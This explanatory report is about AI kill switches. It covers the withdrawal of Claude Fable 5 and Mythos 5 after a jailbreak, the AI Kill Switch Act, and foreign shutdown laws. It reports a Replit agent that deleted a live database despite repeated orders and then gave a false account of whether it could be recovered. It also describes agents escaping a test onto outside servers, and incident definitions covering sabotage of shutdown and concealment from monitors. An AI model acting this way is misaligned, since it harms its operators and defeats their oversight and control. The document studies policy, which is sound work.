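Companies may have little time to stop an AI agent before it does damage. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a company founder's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Kiteworks. The founder had told it eleven times not to make changes. The agent then reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but this was wrong, and the founder recovered the data manually. A kill switch would have helped only if someone had used it before the delete command finished. If the agent's login had allowed it to read the database but not change it, the command would have failed even with nobody watching.

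## The withdrawal of two Claude models and proposed shutdown laws

A company that rents an AI model can also lose access to it through someone else's decision. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

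### The order of 12 June

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that divert dangerous requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos, which has fewer filters, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented" and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it in a letter.

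Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued the order after learning of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration feared that hostile users could do what the researchers had done, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

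Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that nobody had shown it caused harm, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company later had at least eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt the exploit demonstration, and all succeeded. If those tests were fair, the order prevented little harm, because an attacker who lost Fable could have used another model.

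But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its evidence. Officials may have worried more about future jailbreaks than about this one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. It also warned that withdrawing a model over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is plausible, since Anthropic suspects that no company can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

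In most of the earlier cases, an organisation had good evidence of harm and was slow to act. Here the government acted within days, on evidence that the company and its users could not examine.

### The cost of a blunt stop

Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This probably counts everyone who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. They lost access for almost three weeks, though Anthropic's other models kept working and many could switch to them.

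Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order as written would have cut off a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the actual suspension was even less selective. European trading firms can avoid this problem because they must be able to trace each trading order to its source. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make a similar order easier to obey, but companies would have to collect identity documents from many people.

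A less selective intervention needs stronger evidence of danger because it cuts off more honest users, whether or not the danger is real. As an invented example, suppose the jailbreak would have caused $1 billion of damage if it was as dangerous as the government feared. A full withdrawal that cost honest users $500 million would have been worthwhile only if the chance of that damage was above 50%. A filter aimed at the one technique might cost users $5 million in wrongly refused requests, so it would be worthwhile at a chance of about 0.5%.

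A single filter eventually ended the dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic did not have this filter on 12 June. If the danger is immediate, a government may be right to order a broad stop while engineers build a more precise safeguard.

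On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after a Commerce Department centre tested the new safeguards, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet an executive order signed earlier that month had set up only a voluntary review scheme for new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory approval. Perez notes that the government neither published the June directive nor stated its legal basis.

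### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Their bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for such cases.

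U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out every new model. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have required Anthropic to be able to stop it in 2026. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could perhaps count revenue from all of a company's models together. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that rule into the bill.

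A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Anthropic showed in June that it could already cut off every user's access. The ability to suspend a pattern of use is more useful, because it might let a company block one jailbreak without withdrawing the model. It is also harder to build, as the weeks of work on Fable's filter suggest.

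The sponsors say the bill would "establish a graduated response framework", but under its text the department would only have to consider requiring one. The possible measures include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The last is close to the reversible pause in the first section's example, since customers keep a working service while somebody investigates.

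The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

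Sabotage, concealment and loss of control can come before serious damage, so the department would not always have to wait for a disaster. But it could not issue an order solely because it expected an incident. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Credible risk appears only in the bill's part about graduated measures, not in the emergency power.

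The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the ordered action would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check the company's compliance itself and report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules favour speed, which is reasonable in an emergency, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them. Restarting was the hard part in June and took more than two weeks of negotiation. OpenAI's breach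 followed a restart that came too soon.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. Over a year, the lower fine would total $730 million, more than the smallest covered company earns from its system. The higher one would total $7.3 billion, which the most successful developers might be able to pay. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a company would find harder to treat as a business expense.

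### Whether it would have covered the events behind it

The bill probably would not have applied to either the Hugging Face breach or the trouble over Anthropic's models, though its sponsors say it addresses both.

An event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that the test legally ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and another company's servers do not qualify. The department's reading is the better one, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown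 order would certainly dispute that reading.

A bigger obstacle is that most of the agents used an unreleased model, and the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others and earns money from. The known costs were far below $100 million and nobody died, so the department would have had to rely on concealment or loss of control.

The June order fits no better. Amazon's researchers had made Fable do something its filters should have blocked, and no known damage followed. They were looking for weaknesses, which closely resembles structured testing, although a lawyer might call the incident a loss of control because the model acted against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting.

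Congress could fix the first problem by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already has a narrower exclusion. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape from the test, so the exclusion would probably not have applied. It is less clear whether the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI.

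Even with a better definition, the bill would have been too slow for the July incident. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents were finished with Hugging Face within five days. The emergency power is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks, or to a company that refuses to act.

### The bill's prospects

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, though he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and their party will control both chambers. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

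The Senate has made little progress. In September it blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from the Republican John Kennedy that would also require developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. Senators refused to speed up the bill's consideration but did not vote on its merits (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*). Wider talks between the parties had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, has introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

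### Europe, Asia and the American states

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the "stop" button rule that Perez criticises. The rule applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. An organisation using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. No public authority can press the button, but national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The European Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model such as Claude. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

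The button rule does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law gives officials the power to stop a model after reading a report, so the laws improve detection but leave intervention to the company. Reports could still lead to a stop indirectly, since a company may act sooner if it knows it will have to explain itself. They could also give Congress the evidence it needs to write better rules.

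| Law | Who must provide or carry out a stop | Who can order one | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | In committee |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Authorities can order a withdrawal from the market | High-risk duties postponed |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers, after a serious incident | State agencies | In force |
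| SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | In force |
| RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it runs. The Chinese measures mostly let regulators suspend a service. California's Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but California does not require a stop when a model escapes control.

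The count understates what governments can do, because Perez left out general enforcement powers and laws that are not mainly about AI. The June order used export controls, which were not designed to stop a running model but did so within hours. The AI laws mostly lack a procedure that sets out what evidence an official needs, who can object and under what conditions a model can restart.

A federal law might also weaken the state ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would as introduced stop states from adding requirements for incident reports, outside audits and risk disclosure. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

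### The case against a mandated kill switch

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that one country's switch would not work without the cooperation of the companies that supply the models and infrastructure (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

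This argument is strong when an agent is attacking Britain from servers abroad, but much weaker when the danger comes from a system that British organisations are using themselves. If a model began giving hospitals dangerous advice, blocking it in Britain would protect British patients whatever happened elsewhere. The argument is also weaker in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. But no American order could recall a model that anyone can download and run, because the developer does not control the copies.

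Bill Gates raised a different objection, telling NBC News that AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July breach partly supports him, since OpenAI's agents stopped once staff decided to stop them. But monitoring alone did not stop the test in June, when the alarm was correct but no rule required staff to act on it.

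The AI Kill Switch Act would not require such a rule either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Adding that requirement to the federal bill would probably do more good than requiring a shutdown capability, which the leading developers largely have already.

A government could also abuse a shutdown power. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence shows that the June order was a punishment, but Anthropic has reason to fear that the next one might be. Bove suggests that the threat of another shutdown could remain a concern as Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public.

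The bill would improve on the June process in this respect, because it requires a defined incident and a report to Congress, and allows for court review. Anthropic has said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a "transparent, fair, clear" process. The bill's protections are still limited, because it sets no standard of proof and would let an official order a shutdown without first going to a judge. An American workplace inspector cannot do that to a refinery. The bill would also leave the export-control power in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could use that power again.

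Much of the harm from stopping a model would fall on its customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity, and McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. Losing Fable was tolerable partly because few customers could have come to depend on it in three days. A model that had run a bank's payments or a hospital's appointments for two years would be much harder to remove, and stopping it suddenly could do more harm than the fault that prompted the order. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but does not require customers to keep a substitute ready. A hospital could still prepare one by testing a second model from another company, though the government might stop both models together if they had the same weakness.
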